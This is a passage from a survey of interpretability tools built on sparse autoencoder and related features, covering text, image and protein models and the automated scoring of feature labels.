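As with steering, a strong edit to one feature also changes others that overlap with it. The researchers tried to correct this by adjusting the edited strengths until the encoder produced the intended values from the resulting embedding. This reduced the error when they switched a feature on, but not when they switched one off.

Linus Lee's Prism (2024), which *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* cites as related work, applies a similar idea to editing text. Prism uses a model that turns an embedding back into a sentence, so a user sees each edit as a rewritten passage. Its features include "Sweet Treats and Baking", "Written in French language" and nautical themes. When Lee added the nautical direction to a short passage about software for clearer thinking, the new passage was about sailors and vessels, and it lost much of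 the original phrasing.

Lee's alternative, called feature gradients, starts from the same edit. It runs the edited embedding through the encoder, measures how far every feature is from its intended strength, and adjusts the embedding to reduce the difference, repeating these steps several hundred times. The resulting passage kept more of the original's structure, though "prolific dreamers" became "prolific swimmers". Lee's impression, from making hundreds of edits rather than from a controlled comparison, is that simple addition suits broad changes of topic or style, and feature gradients suit narrow changes such as adding a particular word.

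Other tools apply features to people's own documents. *Tour the Latent Estate*, by enjalot, presents version 0.6 of Latent Scope, which has one search bar for finding similar texts, choosing a cluster or filtering by an SAE feature. In a demonstration collection of dad jokes, a user can filter for jokes about "cattle and bovine animals" with feature 6215, one of about 25,000 in the dictionary. A companion site, Latent Taxonomy, gives each feature its own page, so a user can look one up before filtering by it.

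An interactive article by the same developer lets readers steer the joke search. They can add the cattle feature to the embedding of an ordinary query, or combine a few features at chosen strengths and search without text. Both demonstrate what an interface could do, but enjalot reports no measurements of whether they help people search better.

### Comparing collections of text

In December 2025 a toolkit appeared that treats features as ready-made labels for any text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it builds a document vector from token-level features. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and keep every feature's highest strength on any token. A feature with strengths of 0, 4 and 1 on three tokens therefore gets a 4. The result has 65,536 entries, almost all with labels. The model that reads the text doesn't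 have to be the one that wrote it, so the same dictionary can describe the output of any chatbot. (The dictionary came from Goodfire, whose interface limited each text to 2,048 tokens.)

To compare two collections, the toolkit finds the share of documents in each where a feature fires, then ranks the features by the difference between those shares. Jiang and colleagues first tested this on known differences, using film descriptions from different genres and answers that one model gave in different tones. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Users still need to read the labels carefully. An earlier write-up of the project listed the top three features for an "organized" tone. Two concerned question-and-answer formats, and the third was labelled as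 the Qt software framework and other technology terms beginning with Q.

The team then compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models of the time. A language model turned the top features into at most ten hypotheses, and a language-model judge checked every answer against each hypothesis. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than any of the others, and invited further discussion 46 points more often. When asked a muddled riddle about eggs in a carton and a basket, it listed several possible readings and offered to reconsider.

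The rival method had a language model read pairs of answers, note the differences and summarise or cluster them. It used two to eight times as many tokens, and the differences it found were smaller on average. The toolkit saves more tokens as the number of comparisons grows, because it can reuse its features while the rival method has to read the answers again. In the earlier write-up, comparing three models with the rest took 3.5 million tokens with features and 25.3 million without. In both cases, the size of each difference depends on how the judge reads the answers.

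A second task is to find unexpected connections within one collection. The toolkit measures how often two features fire in the same documents, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of documents in which feature i fires, and p(i, j) is the share in which both features fire. The score is 0 if the features are independent. It is 1 if, for example, both fire in the same 10 of 1,000 documents and in no others. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the toolkit keeps only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

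Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with planted connections, including Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The toolkit recovered the connections. A language model that read the whole collection found them in some orderings of the texts but not others.

In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language tended to occur with features for race, gender and religion. A language-model judge confirmed most of the broader links the team proposed. However, a person still has to work out what each pair has in common, and the labels are of limited help. According to the earlier write-up, 537 features shared the label "Offensive request from the user", and such features often fired on inoffensive text.

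### Findings tested on new text

The toolkit's most convincing result concerns the data used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts co-occurred with features for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts to test the model and found that it also used the phrase, especially on problems with several parts and a named character, and to some extent on programming questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested for comparison, never used the phrase.

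This is a much stronger test than asking a judge to reread the original data, because the researchers made a prediction and checked it on text the model hadn't yet written. Tulu's documentation also supports the explanation, since it shows that the developers gave the phrase as a formatting instruction to the model that generated the training data.

The team also tested another finding on new prompts. Across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, role-play prompts were increasingly associated with answers that personified objects. The trend held on 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 personified objects almost every time. A language model was again used to identify personification.

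### Clustering and retrieval by style

Ordinary embeddings tend to group documents by subject. Each entry of a feature vector has a label, so a user can keep only the entries for tone, for example, and cluster documents on those. The toolkit measures the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. In a made-up set of 960 news paragraphs, this method recovered groupings by topic, sentiment, time frame or writing style better than the baselines, which mostly found topics.

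The team also clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, using 500 features related to step-by-step reasoning. The three clusters differed in how people wrote the solutions. One used words such as "first" and "then", another linked steps with "so" and "since", and the last consisted of direct calculations. Ordinary embeddings instead separated problems about money, time and counting objects.

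To check the clusters, a language model read only their descriptions and tried to assign each solution to its original cluster. It was right for 55 to 75 per cent of solutions in the style clusters, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. For ordinary embeddings the range was 42 to 98 per cent, with two of the three clusters above 90. The style clusters are therefore real but not sharply separated. In the earlier write-up, the team also clustered tweets by features for sentiment or emotion, but neither these clusters nor those from ordinary embeddings matched human labels. The team explains that the measure counts every feature equally, though nothing in training made equal differences equally meaningful.

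Retrieval by property gave clearer gains. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding found a text about loops, while the toolkit found one that kept repeating a French phrase. Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark from six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, and used a language model to judge which texts were relevant. Features matched or beat the rival methods in most cases. They did best on chat answers and reasoning traces, which resemble the conversations used to train the dictionary. Combining features with the strongest ordinary embedding method beat either alone, so the two seem to capture different information.

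### Hypotheses about labelled text

Unlike the toolkit, which looks for any pattern in a collection, HypotheSAEs looks for features of the text that predict a recorded outcome, such as the clicks on a headline. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a small autoencoder, with around a thousand features, on embeddings of the documents. They then predict the outcome from these features with a Lasso regression, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero, and tune it until 20 features remain. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly and describes the difference, which serves as a hypothesis about what predicts the outcome.

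The measure of a hypothesis is its separation score:

S = |average outcome with the concept − average outcome without it|

Yelp restaurant reviews that mention food poisoning, for example, give 2.32 fewer stars on average. They are so rare that mentioning food poisoning explains only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, but a restaurant owner would still want to know about them.

Lasso selects features, but the user reads labels, and a bad label could lose the connection with the outcome. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

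S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / n

where m is the lower of the label's precision and recall. The denominator n is either the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the feature is off, whichever is lower. If a feature separates outcomes by 0.30, m is 0.9 and n is 0.95, then δ is about 0.11 and the label must separate them by at least 0.19. With less accurate labels the guarantee soon becomes empty. The average label in the study had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.84, which allows a loss of at least 0.16, as large as nearly all the effects the method found in headlines.

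The real test is therefore on documents that played no part in finding the hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini marked which of these documents contained each concept, and a regression tested all 20 hypotheses together, so that near-duplicates gained little. To allow for testing 20 at once, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05. They did this for headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches in the US Congress, and compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods:

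| Method | How it finds hypotheses | Significant, out of 60 | Time and cost for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Labels predictive SAE features | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | Labels units of a network trained on the outcome | 24 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Labels clusters of similar documents | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | Asks a language model to propose and refine ideas | 20 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

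The final version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* adds a test of whether the autoencoder matters, replacing it while keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The best substitute produced 30 significant hypotheses, compared with 45 for the autoencoder, and its labels were less accurate. Three recruited researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for the headlines and Congress datasets. By majority vote, they found 24 of 30 helpful and 29 of 30 interpretable.

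These findings have firmer support than most of the toolkit's because the clicks, star ratings and party memberships come from records rather than a language model's output. The headline data is especially good because the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so even this experiment doesn't prove that mentioning surprise caused the extra clicks.

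In the Congress results, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers from 2005 to 2007, the period studied, so the phrase probably reflects their control of the proceedings more than their beliefs. Other hypotheses were more informative. An older study had found that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, and HypotheSAEs added that they criticised the companies. In a larger run, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 remained significant after the researchers accounted for the older study's 300 partisan phrases. Visitors to the project's website can browse all the features for the three collections and see how well each predicts the outcome.

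Later work makes the statistics more careful. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a framework from economics, combines a search for many hypotheses with formal tests designed to handle many at once. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can look for differences within a policy area or a period. For example, if one party talks about cost more than another in health debates but less in defence debates, the two differences could cancel out across all speeches, and the original method would miss both.

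## Case reports from image models

A feature page for an image model has to show where in a picture a feature fires, much as a page for a text model highlights words. Most recent image networks are vision transformers, which cut a picture into a grid of square patches and compute an activation for each one, so every feature has a strength on every patch. Feature pages show these strengths as heatmaps and collect example images in galleries, and some also include synthetic pictures.

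### Heatmaps, galleries and synthetic images

A heatmap colours each patch of an image by the feature's strength there. The brightest patch may not contain what the feature detects, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give an example from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In one picture, a feature they call "Despair" fired most strongly on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the network and found that the patches that contributed most showed spilled pills. The feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

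To check this tracing method, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and inserted patches of the original in order of importance. Patches ranked by tracing restored the feature's activation much faster than patches ranked by the heatmap. The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between heatmap and cause were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14 per cent in layer 22. Most heatmaps are probably a fair guide to location, but a user can't tell from the heatmap alone which ones are wrong.

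Galleries of top images, like lists of top passages, can leave it unclear which shared property a feature responds to, and a photograph contains more candidates. Ten pictures of rabbits may also share fur, grass and a blurred background. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search that starts from one part of a picture. The user selects patches, and the autoencoder finds similar examples in other images.

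To make a synthetic image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a neuron or feature. The result isn't limited to what a dataset contains, but it may have little to do with how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by deliberately adding a small circuit to an image classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimised, and changes the classifier's behaviour accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic image showed a doughnut. Changing the synthetic images for the whole final layer reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

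Few users will encounter a sabotaged network, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images largely along different paths from natural ones. They still consider such images useful for studying a network. They tested the network's own units, but the same optimisation can produce images for SAE features, so caution seems sensible there too.

### DinoVision

The Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025) is an interactive map of 32,000 features from DINOv2, an image network that Meta trained without labels. DINOv2 divides each picture into a grid of 256 patches and adds five tokens that don't correspond to any patch: a summary token called CLS and four registers, which the network can use for information about the whole scene. Clicking a point on the map opens example images with heatmaps, and the extra tokens appear below the grid.

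The map is a UMAP of the features' directions. Larger points are features that fire more often and more strongly, and lines join features that regularly occur together. The lines and the distances carry different information. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the tool, reports a correlation of only 0.28 between how often two features fire together and how similar their directions are. A user can look for variants of a concept among nearby points and follow the lines to see what else tends to be in the picture. Some features with opposite meanings, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions, so a search for the most similar features would miss the connection between them.

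To learn which features matter for a task, Fel and colleagues used linear models that take DINOv2's activations as input and predict an object's class, its outline or the distance to each point. They scored each feature by multiplying its average strength by its weight in the linear model.

For many object classes, one of the three most important features was what the researchers call an "Elsewhere" feature. The one for rabbits fires on everything except the rabbit, but it stopped firing when the researchers masked the rabbit. It seems to represent a patch outside the rabbit in a picture that contains one. A user with only the heatmap might mistake it for a background detector and conclude that the classifier relies on grass.

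The 50 most important features for outlining objects all fire along edges and contours. To study the features used for judging distance, the researchers removed particular cues from images and watched which features changed. They found three groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

Hundreds of features fire only on the registers, and one fires only on CLS. A page that showed only patches would make the register features look dead. These features appear to track properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. This interpretation rests on example images, so it has less support than the "Elsewhere" finding, which the masking test backs up. The importance scores describe what a linear model can use from DINOv2, which may differ from what DINOv2 itself uses to compute its output.

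### DisParQ

The concept browser that Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues published in *DisParQ* (October 2026) avoids overlapping heatmaps. Its dictionary is a set of 1,024 learned reference vectors, not an SAE. For each picture, the program picks at most 16 of these vectors and assigns every patch to exactly one of them. The overlay therefore looks like a jigsaw, with separate pieces for a bird's head, wing and tail.

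The visualiser covers five datasets: birds, cars, dogs, flowers, and a mixed set of objects with annotated parts. A user can open a picture to see its concepts and where they are, or open a concept to see its strongest, typical and weakest matches. The concept's page also lists the classes it appears in most and the concepts that most often appear with it.

Showing the full range of matches helps a user decide how broad a concept is. If the strongest matches are all mallards' heads and the weakest are the heads of other ducks, "duck's head" would be a better name than "mallard's head". Weak matches may be misleading, though, because every patch has to be assigned to one of the picture's concepts, even if none fits well.

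The list of classes helps with a different mistake, which is to assume that a concept that looks like "wheel" occurs on every make of car. If it occurs almost entirely on one make, it partly identifies that make. The list can only compare classes within a dataset, because Pardyl and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset.

They also tested which concepts affect a prediction by removing one at a time. In 25 examples, the four most important concepts accounted for 56 to 100 per cent of the total support that the test found for the predicted class. For a blue jay, the head and wing alone accounted for 81 per cent. These predictions come from a version of DINOv2's output that DisParQ rebuilds from its concepts. A classifier trained on the rebuilt version is almost as accurate on ImageNet as one trained on the original (83.2 against 83.4 per cent), but the two could still reach the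 same answers for different reasons. (In a survey, 120 people rated DisParQ's concepts as more consistent than those of two rival methods.)

### VisualScratchpad

The tools above show what an image network has detected. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding out which of those detections a chatbot uses when it answers a question about a picture. The tool works with vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns the picture into tokens and a language model processes them along with the text. The demo for an earlier tool, PatchSAE, lets users inspect features of image networks, but it can't alter features or run a vision-language model.

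VisualScratchpad's dictionary has 32,768 features, learned from CLIP activations of 1,024 numbers each. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries for six of the encoder's 24 layers. Dictionaries from early layers mostly contain colours and textures, those from middle layers objects, and those from late layers whole scenes. They used layer 18 for their case studies because its features match objects well.

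A picture can activate hundreds of features, so the tool ranks them separately for each word of the question or answer. It takes the attention that the language model pays from that word to each patch, averaged over all layers and attention heads, and computes:

score of feature j = Σ_p a_p z_pj

where a_p is the attention to patch p and z_pj is the feature's strength there. Suppose a picture has three patches and the word "hand" gives them attention of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A table feature has strengths of 4, 4 and 0, and a glove feature has 0, 0 and 5. A plain average would put the table first, with 2.7 against 1.7. Weighted by attention, the glove scores 4.0 and the table 0.8.

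This ranking is a good way to find candidate features, but weak evidence that the language model used them. Han and colleagues showed that the patch where a feature fires may not contain what caused it to fire. Attention to a patch also doesn't show which of the patch's many features affected the answer. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't track image information as the language model transforms it.

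The tool therefore lets users alter features and rerun the model. As with the "echo" features in Llama 3, users often have to remove several related features together. To help them find such groups, VisualScratchpad draws a heatmap with a row for each word and a column for each feature. It discards the top 2 per cent of features by average strength and the top 2 per cent by frequency, since their examples tend to mix unrelated things. It then keeps the 20 highest-scoring features for each word, so a ten-word answer produces between 20 and 200 columns, depending on how much the words' lists overlap. Finally, it places features with similar patterns across the words next to one another.

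In one demonstration, the model's caption for an underwater photograph had four main topics, and the heatmap had four matching groups. Setting one group to zero removed its topic from the caption and left the rest intact. This is better evidence than the ranking alone, because each group affected its own part of the text and the other groups served as a comparison.

Other panels plot how often and how strongly each feature fires, map the features' directions with UMAP, and show reference images with the active regions marked. Users can also classify a picture with CLIP using their own list of classes, and strengthen or remove features.

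Lim and colleagues report three cases in which LLaVA-Next-8B, an open vision-language model, got an answer wrong or missed a possible one.

**The gloved hand.** Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, the model wrongly chose the surface. Its attention was on the hand, where features for knitted gloves were active. The researchers suspected that the model didn't connect gloves with the word "hand". When they changed the question to mention a hand with a mitten, it answered correctly. This fits their explanation, but the new wording also gives the model a strong hint. The picture comes from MMVP, a test set of paired images that are hard for CLIP to tell apart. An easy control would be to ask the reworded question about the other picture in the pair. If the model still chose the hand when that was the wrong answer, the hint would be the better explanation.

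**The walker mistaken for a chair.** The model answered "sitting" when asked whether an elderly person was sitting or standing. It attended to the person's walker, but features for wheelchairs and sitting were active. Removing them changed the answer to "standing". This is the best supported of the cases because the researchers altered the suspected cause and kept the question the same. However, the question had only two possible answers, and changing the answer took two rounds of removing features. Removing the same number of unrelated features would show whether any disturbance could change the answer. It would also help to know whether the edited model can still recognise someone who is sitting.

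**The duck-rabbit.** The researchers showed the model the well-known drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, though rabbit features were also active. When the researchers removed the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, the model described a rabbit. The active rabbit features show that the encoder had picked up some sign of the second reading. The changed description is weaker evidence, because strengthening rabbit features might make the model describe a rabbit even when shown an ordinary duck. Removing the duck features without strengthening anything would have been a cleaner test.

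Three chosen cases can show that a tool works at least sometimes, and that a wrong answer can occur even when the encoder has detected something relevant. Measuring how common each kind of failure is, and how often the tool would find its cause, would require a random sample of wrong answers. Someone would have to record a proposed cause for each before editing anything, then count how many edits corrected the answer without making other answers worse. Lim and colleagues report no such success rate, and they note that the interface isn't built for large automated experiments. For now, the tool is most useful for suggesting explanations to test.

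### Painting with features

People can also use features to control image generation. In 2025, Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced Paint With Ember, which lets people paint concepts onto a canvas. The tool edits a layer that determines the overall composition in SDXL-Turbo, an image generator. This layer has 256 patches, and Goodfire's dictionary for it has 10,240 features.

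Individual features were too detailed to paint with, so the tool groups them. It lists every feature's strength on every patch in a large table, Z, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

Z ≈ P × F

P records how strongly each group is present on each patch, and F records which features make up each group. Dragging a boat across the canvas changes P, while turning a sailing boat into a ship with larger sails changes F. Goodfire found that three to eight groups usually divided a picture into the most intuitive parts. Painting with a group for a cat's head produced a cat's head, while painting with only the group's strongest feature produced a strange creature.

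Some features describe actions. Painting a "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. Painting a feature for hands on a distressed face onto a monkey gave it paws in the same position, so the feature seems to represent the gesture rather than human hands specifically. Painting shows how a feature adapts to new subjects, which a gallery doesn't, though these are again selected examples.

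Goodfire also published a searchable UMAP of the features, with an icon and a label for each. To make an icon, the generator drew a picture with no prompt while the tool steered it towards the feature. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the label from three of these pictures. These therefore describe what a feature produces, whereas most feature pages describe what activates it. The icons and labels fail for features that encode position, such as one active only in the four corners of an image. The generator still has to draw something, and Goodfire warns that the resulting pictures and labels are often misleading.

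### A check from biology

Whether an image feature means "despair" is partly a matter of opinion, but features in protein models can be compared with annotations that biologists have made over decades. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) learned 10,240 features for each of the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a network that reads a protein as a string of amino acids. Their browser shows where each feature fires along the string and on the folded protein, plots similar features together, and lists matches with Swiss-Prot, a database of expert annotations.

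They used half of 50,000 proteins to match the features to 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, and the other half to confirm the matches. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they shuffled the network's weights and trained new autoencoders, no features matched these concepts, but hundreds still matched single amino acids, so a feature for one amino acid is poor evidence that a network has learned any biology.

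The matching rule is generous because it counts a feature as finding a region of a protein if the feature fires anywhere inside it. One feature fires on only two positions in regions hundreds of amino acids long. Its ordinary recall would be 0.011, but under this rule it is 1. The rule suits features that mark part of a region, but a matched label doesn't mean that the feature covers the whole region. Features with the same label can also differ in what they respond to. Three neighbouring features matched the same type of barrel-shaped protein, but only one was specific to that type, while the others responded to such barrels more generally.

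The annotations can be wrong too. Feature 939 fires on a short pattern called a Nudix box. One protein that activated it strongly had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, so the feature looked mistaken. Simon and Zou then found the pattern listed for that protein in another database, InterPro. Another feature suggests binding sites that no database lists, but confirming them would take further work.

Most features match nothing in Swiss-Prot, so users have to interpret them in other ways. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) offers a second visualiser for protein features, partly to help researchers form hypotheses about useful features with no known function. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that interpretation still relies heavily on experts reading features by hand, and recommends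 interactive tools like InterPLM to speed it up.

Laboratory data can provide a further test, since it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared annotated features with experiments that measure how mutations damage proteins. Proteins lost more function when a mutation weakened a feature at more positions, even though the researchers hadn't used the experimental results to find the features.

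## Automated scores for feature labels

Errors in labels carry over to any search or map that relies on them, as most of those described earlier do, and can also affect later research. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe features and had a language model grade the descriptions against existing labels. They then read 100 descriptions that scored zero. Clear mistakes by the trained model accounted for only 27 per cent of these scores, while poor original labels accounted for 43.5 per cent and grading errors for 11 per cent. Most of the rest involved features that fire too rarely to describe well.

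Label scores help find such errors. A language model, called the judge, uses a label to predict where the feature fires. If the predictions are accurate, the label gets a high score.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring with its 2023 neuron labels. The judge reads the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predicted activations p, taken over all tokens in all the passages:

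r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2. If the judge predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97. If it predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is −0.44, even though the label led it to the right passage.

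Detection is more forgiving. The judge reads the label and several passages, and picks those in which the feature fires, without having to say where. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues introduced both methods as cheaper alternatives to simulation. (Similar scores exist for whole documents, such as the astronomy abstracts discussed earlier, and for images.)

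Using both detection and fuzzing helps show what is wrong with a label. For example, a feature might fire only on "the" before the name of a ship but be labeled "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing because the judge accepts every marked "the" and rejects most other marked words. It fails at detection because nearly every passage contains "the", whether or not the feature fires there.

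With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features costs about $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper of two simulation methods. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Ranking passages by how similar their embeddings are to the label's costs about $50, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.32.

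To compare ways of writing labels, the team tested more than 500 features, each on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. The activating passages included ten from each tenth of the activation distribution. Testing only on strong examples would have hidden the weakness, described earlier, of labels written from the strongest examples alone. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored about the same as labels written by a person.

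### Why a balanced test can mislead

Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers, which researchers often summarise with three numbers:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TP is the number of active examples the judge accepts, FP is the number of inactive examples it accepts, and FN is the number of active examples it rejects. Precision therefore depends on how many inactive examples are in the test. Suppose that a judge using a certain label accepts 90 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of inactive ones:

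| Passages in the test | Active accepted | Inactive accepted | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active, 100 inactive | 90 | 5 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10,000, of which 1% are active | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 1 million, of which 0.01% are active | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 0.004 |

Every row has the same label, the same judge and the same balanced accuracy of 92.5 per cent, which is the average of the judge's success rates on active and inactive examples. The bottom row is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of relevant contexts. So even when a label scores above 90 per cent, the feature will usually not fire where the label fits.

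A perfect result on a small test doesn't solve this problem. If the judge rejects all 100 inactive passages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, precision would be only about 23 per cent for a feature that fires in 1 per cent of passages. Measuring precision for rare features requires thousands of inactive passages, or a deliberate search for those the judge is most likely to accept by mistake.

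### Scores based on a feature's effect

The scores above test whether a label predicts when a feature fires. To test whether a label describes what a feature does, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring. They generate text from the same prompt with and without steering the feature, then measure how much more likely a language model finds the label after reading the steered text:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

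If steering raises the label's probability from 0.02 to 0.08, that prompt contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score. Very strong steering could make the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but not informative. The researchers therefore compare features at the same steering strength, measured by how much the steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than features from a randomly initialised SAE, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem bad may just have the wrong kind of label.

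Liu and Deng chose features for ablation using a coherence test that needs no labels. A feature passes if the ten tokens it raises most have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. The results mostly matched those of a language-model judge (Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the final layer. Failing the test is therefore not a sign of a bad feature, particularly in early layers.

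Anyone who tests thousands of features for an effect will find some that pass by chance. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses this with repeated ablations and a statistical procedure that limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass.

### How much of a score comes from the label?

A judge's score is evidence for a label only if the test is hard to pass without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that it isn't always hard. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 Small, inactive examples have an average of 3.6 marked tokens and active ones 1.9. A rule that ignores the label and rejects any example with the number of marks used for inactive examples has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. A version that doesn't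 need to know that number in advance scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges.

Simulation tests can have similar flaws. In most of the stored passages, the strongest activation is on the middle token, so predicting 1 there and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's neuron data, which mixes top passages with random ones, knowing only each passage's average activation would give 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions.

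The existence of these shortcuts doesn't show that the judges used them. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of one of the original judges, Llama 3.1 70B, barely changed. A preregistered test also did not show that the flaws change which features rank highest, although it might have missed a moderate effect. Judges can evidently use labels when they have to. On passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This comparison is more informative than the 0.331 alone and would be a useful addition to any feature page that displays a score.

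Scores also depend partly on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the labels' wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores in the smaller model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent.

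To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means a feature keeps roughly the same score when the test changes. When only the wording of the labels changed, detection had values of 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models, but fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27. When the examples changed, every score was unreliable. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one random draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features were much steadier, so these scores are better for describing a whole dictionary than for sorting its feature pages.

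### Revising and falsifying labels

Random inactive passages make an easy test because few of them have anything to do with the label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. For the feature that ConceptViz labels "references to plants", an inactive sentence about roses would show that the label is too broad, while a random one about tax law would not. Ma and colleagues found that these similar sentences expose biases in existing labelling methods. They also improved labels by refining them over several rounds and by dividing them into components, so that a feature with several meanings can have a description for each.

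Labelling models can also use text that doesn't activate a feature. Jiang and colleagues rewrote labels for their document toolkit by showing a language model ten documents that activated each feature and ten that didn't. They also prompted the model to consider the words before each highlighted token, which labels that list trigger words often miss. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from a feature's direction, without examples of text that activates it.

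Abstract labels need especially tough tests. Researchers often find "reasoning" features by looking for those that fire more on worked solutions than on other text, but worked solutions also contain stock phrases. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse dictionaries tend to keep such stable cues and lose the more varied content. They test a feature by inserting tokens associated with it into text without reasoning, and by having a language model search for counterexamples. If a few inserted words activate the feature, its label should mention those words and not reasoning.

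### SAEBench

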